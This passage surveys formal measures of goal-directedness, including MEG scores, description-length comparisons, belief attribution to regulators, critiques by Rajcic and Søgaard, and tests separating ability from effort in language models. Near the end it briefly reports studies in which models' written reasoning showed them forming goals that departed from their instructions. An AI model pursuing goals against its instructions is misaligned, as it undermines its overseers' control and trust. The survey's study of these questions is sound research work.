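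One weakness of the method is that it has to divide all the probability between the two descriptions, even when neither fits well, as with the random path. Another is that the result depends on which kinds of agent are considered. For the path that changes direction, the agent descriptions allowed an occasional change of goal. Without that allowance, the same path favours a device by about a trillion to one.

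The result also depends on how we count computing time. If we ignore it, a device can contain a general program for working out the best way to reach any goal. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of that program to the description, which limits how much better a goal-based description can be. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting computing time as well as length. But if the time agents spend planning is still ignored, almost everything may look like an agent, so they suggest a heavier penalty for goals that take longer to describe.

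### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares predictions that assume a system pursues a goal with random guesses, instead of with predictions that treat the system as a device. Its score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better the goal-based predictions match the system's choices.

Let D be a choice between n options, S what the system observes before choosing, and U the utility, a number for how well the outcome meets the goal. The system may be good or bad at pursuing the goal, so MacDermott and colleagues assume only that its choices are as random as they can be for a given level of success. For a single choice, the probability of option d is then

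p_β(d | s) = exp(β·E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β·E[U | d′, s])

where the sum covers every option d′. If β is 0, the choice is random, and if β is very large, the system almost always picks the best option. The score is

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln p_β(D | S) − ln(1/n)]

with the average taken over the system's actual behaviour.

In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction assigns a probability of 0.8 to moving towards the cheese, which requires β = ln 2. The average logarithm of the probability assigned to the mouse's move is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum here, and one that moved at random would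 score 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its choices perfectly. Similarly, suppose it is 40°F both outdoors and in a room, and we record whether the room's heater runs for the next 90 minutes, which would warm the room to about 66°F. A working heater runs and one that is stuck off doesn't, yet both score 0.69 for the goal of a warm room. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that gives a negative score to anything that does worse than chance, which would give the stuck heater −0.69.

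The marble in the bowl gets the highest possible MEG score if we treat its direction as a choice between rolling towards the bottom and rolling away. Gravity predicts the same movements, but MEG doesn't compare the goal-based explanation with one based on gravity, so it doesn't solve the equilibrium problem. The method of Orseau and colleagues handles this case better, because a simple physical rule can count as evidence against the goal-based explanation.

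MacDermott and colleagues tried the score on a simulated agent in a 4-by-10 grid. The agent had to get from one top corner to the other without stepping onto a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes blew it a square closer to the cliff. When they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. They also made the task easier by adding up to three more goal squares. The score for reaching any of these squares fell, even though the agent still acted optimally. Reaching a goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it when more ways of behaving lead there.

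"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also proves a theorem that applies to the gardener whose leaves block a drain. If raking affects the drain only through the leaves in the corner, her MEG score for controlling the leaves is at least as high as her score for controlling the drain. So MEG can't show that the drain is her real goal and the leaves only a means to it. To find that out, we would still have to move the drain and see where she rakes.

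A system's MEG score depends heavily on which results we measure. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model, a program that produces text, on the text it produces wouldn't be very informative. A strongly goal-directed system can also score low if we don't measure the results it aims for. MacDermott and colleagues treat MEG as a measure of the evidence that the chosen variables provide, so a low score doesn't prove that a system has no goal.

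### Reading beliefs into a regulator

Orseau's and MacDermott's methods both treat a system as though it were pursuing a goal. Virgo and colleagues prove that we can also treat any good regulator as though it had beliefs about its surroundings. Let G be the observer's good set, and R a non-empty set of states inside G that the regulator and its surroundings never leave. Let x be a state of the regulator and y a state of its surroundings. The observer then interprets the regulator as follows:

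- In state x, it believes that y is one of the states for which the pair (x, y) is in R.
- In state x, its goal is that y should be one of the states for which (x, y) is in G.

These beliefs change consistently. After the regulator acts and receives a signal, its next belief includes every state that could follow from those it previously considered possible, given that action and signal. It may also include other states, as if the regulator had forgotten something. Because R lies inside G, the regulator always believes that its goal is met. The converse also holds, so any system that we can interpret in this way, with its actual surroundings as the model, is a good regulator.

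Suppose it stays 40°F outside, we check the room temperature every minute, and the good set is 65°F to 71°F. The thermostat's heater may be on or off at any temperature between about 66°F and 70°F. The natural choice of R therefore gives the thermostat the same belief whether the heater is on or off, that the room is somewhere in that range.

A timer could replace the thermostat, running the heater for 22 minutes and then switching it off for 17. If the room starts at the right temperature, it cycles between about 66.2°F and 70.2°F. With that cycle as R, the theorem allows us to say that, 11 minutes after turning the heater on, the timer "believes" the room is at 68.3°F. This belief is more exact than the thermostat's, even though the timer has no sensor. If the temperature outside falls to 30°F, the timer keeps the same schedule and the belief becomes false.

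Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these interpretations are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its belief never changes. They expect that the same method, applied to a detective whose beliefs change with every clue, would reflect what she really knows. Most systems fall between these extremes.

The beliefs depend on the observer's interpretation. The observer chooses the good set G, the boundary between the regulator and its surroundings, and the set R. Another observer could choose differently and attribute other beliefs to the same system. The system's behaviour limits these choices, because it determines whether the system stays in R. This gives Nagel's translation a precise form in a limited setting. Once an observer has chosen G and R, the statement about goals and beliefs is true exactly when the statement about the system's behaviour is true, so the first adds no predictions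 to the second.

### Whether anyone can measure goals objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They hold that a score reflects only how well a formal model fits a system. They object to tests of a system's behaviour and to tests of its internals.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to behavioural tests concern cases in which every action is equally good. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse that searches for cheese does no better than one that wanders at random. MacDermott and colleagues give both mice a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. This is Scheffler's problem of the missing goal-object. The objection is a good one if the score is meant to measure what the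 mouse wants, but less so if it only measures evidence of goal-directedness.

A more general difficulty is that we can always describe a goal in more detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not tomorrow, and its behaviour may fit all of these equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard think that no general method can tell these goals apart unless someone first defines them precisely, which they consider impractical outside toy examples.

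They also consider two mice that compete for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects the first to do. Game theory can deal with this, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This makes the scores hard to use in practice, though it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure.

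Rajcic and Søgaard criticize an internal test from Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024). By their account, Xu and Rivera trained a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, to judge from a system's internal activity whether it is goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They add that a goal may depend on things outside the system. For example, an astronaut who sets off for the Evening Star is on her way to Venus, even if she doesn't know they are the same planet.

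To support this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained classifiers to predict a network's task from its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. When there were enough networks for reliable statistics, the classifiers did no better than chance. They concluded that the networks don't encode their goals directly.

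The experiment doesn't establish this. A network's weights determine how it sorts any example. If the tasks need different answers, we can run the network on examples of both and see which it gets right, so the information must be in the weights even if these classifiers couldn't extract it. If one network could do both tasks equally well, it is unclear why its weights should reveal which one was its goal. The experiment also differs from Xu and Rivera's test, which used internal activity rather than weights.

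The best reply to the whole argument is that a measurement can be relative without being a matter of opinion. A passenger has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and anyone can measure either. Similarly, once we fix the variables, the possible goals and the rival explanations, anyone who does the calculation correctly gets the same score. Experiments can also rule out some goals. If we replace the cheese with bread and the mouse still runs to it, the goal wasn't specifically cheese.

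The comparison with speed is imperfect because we can convert a speed relative to the train into one relative to the ground, but no general rule converts a score for one choice of variables into a score for another. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using the scores as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the scores only where those assumptions are reasonable.

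### Separating ability from effort in language models

Tests on language models have to distinguish a model that isn't pursuing a goal from one that can't reach it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method that Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed in *Evaluating the goal-directedness of large language models* (2025). Everitt's team first measures a model's relevant abilities in controlled settings, then works out the best the model could do with them and compares this with what it does.

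For example, suppose a model adds two numbers correctly 90% of the time when that is the whole task. If a larger task needs two such sums and the errors are independent, a model that fully uses its ability should succeed about 81% of the time. If it does, its failures are not evidence that it lacks the goal. If it succeeds only 50% of the time, it may not be using its full ability, or combining the two sums may be a separate skill that we didn't test.

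Other researchers read the reasoning that models write down as they work. Rajcic and Søgaard cite studies in which this reasoning showed models forming goals that departed from their instructions. They think the method depends too much on the reader's judgement, and that it is uncertain how often such behaviour would occur in real use. They prefer to watch many agents interact in realistic simulations, though they concede that people may come to use language models in ways that today's simulations don't include.

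Everitt's comparison also applies to heaters. On a 10°F day, our heater runs constantly and the room still settles at 60°F. The heater fails if we judge it by the result, but it does as well as possible given what it can do. A heater that is stuck on would do equally well that day, so we would have to repeat the test in milder weather to tell the two apart.
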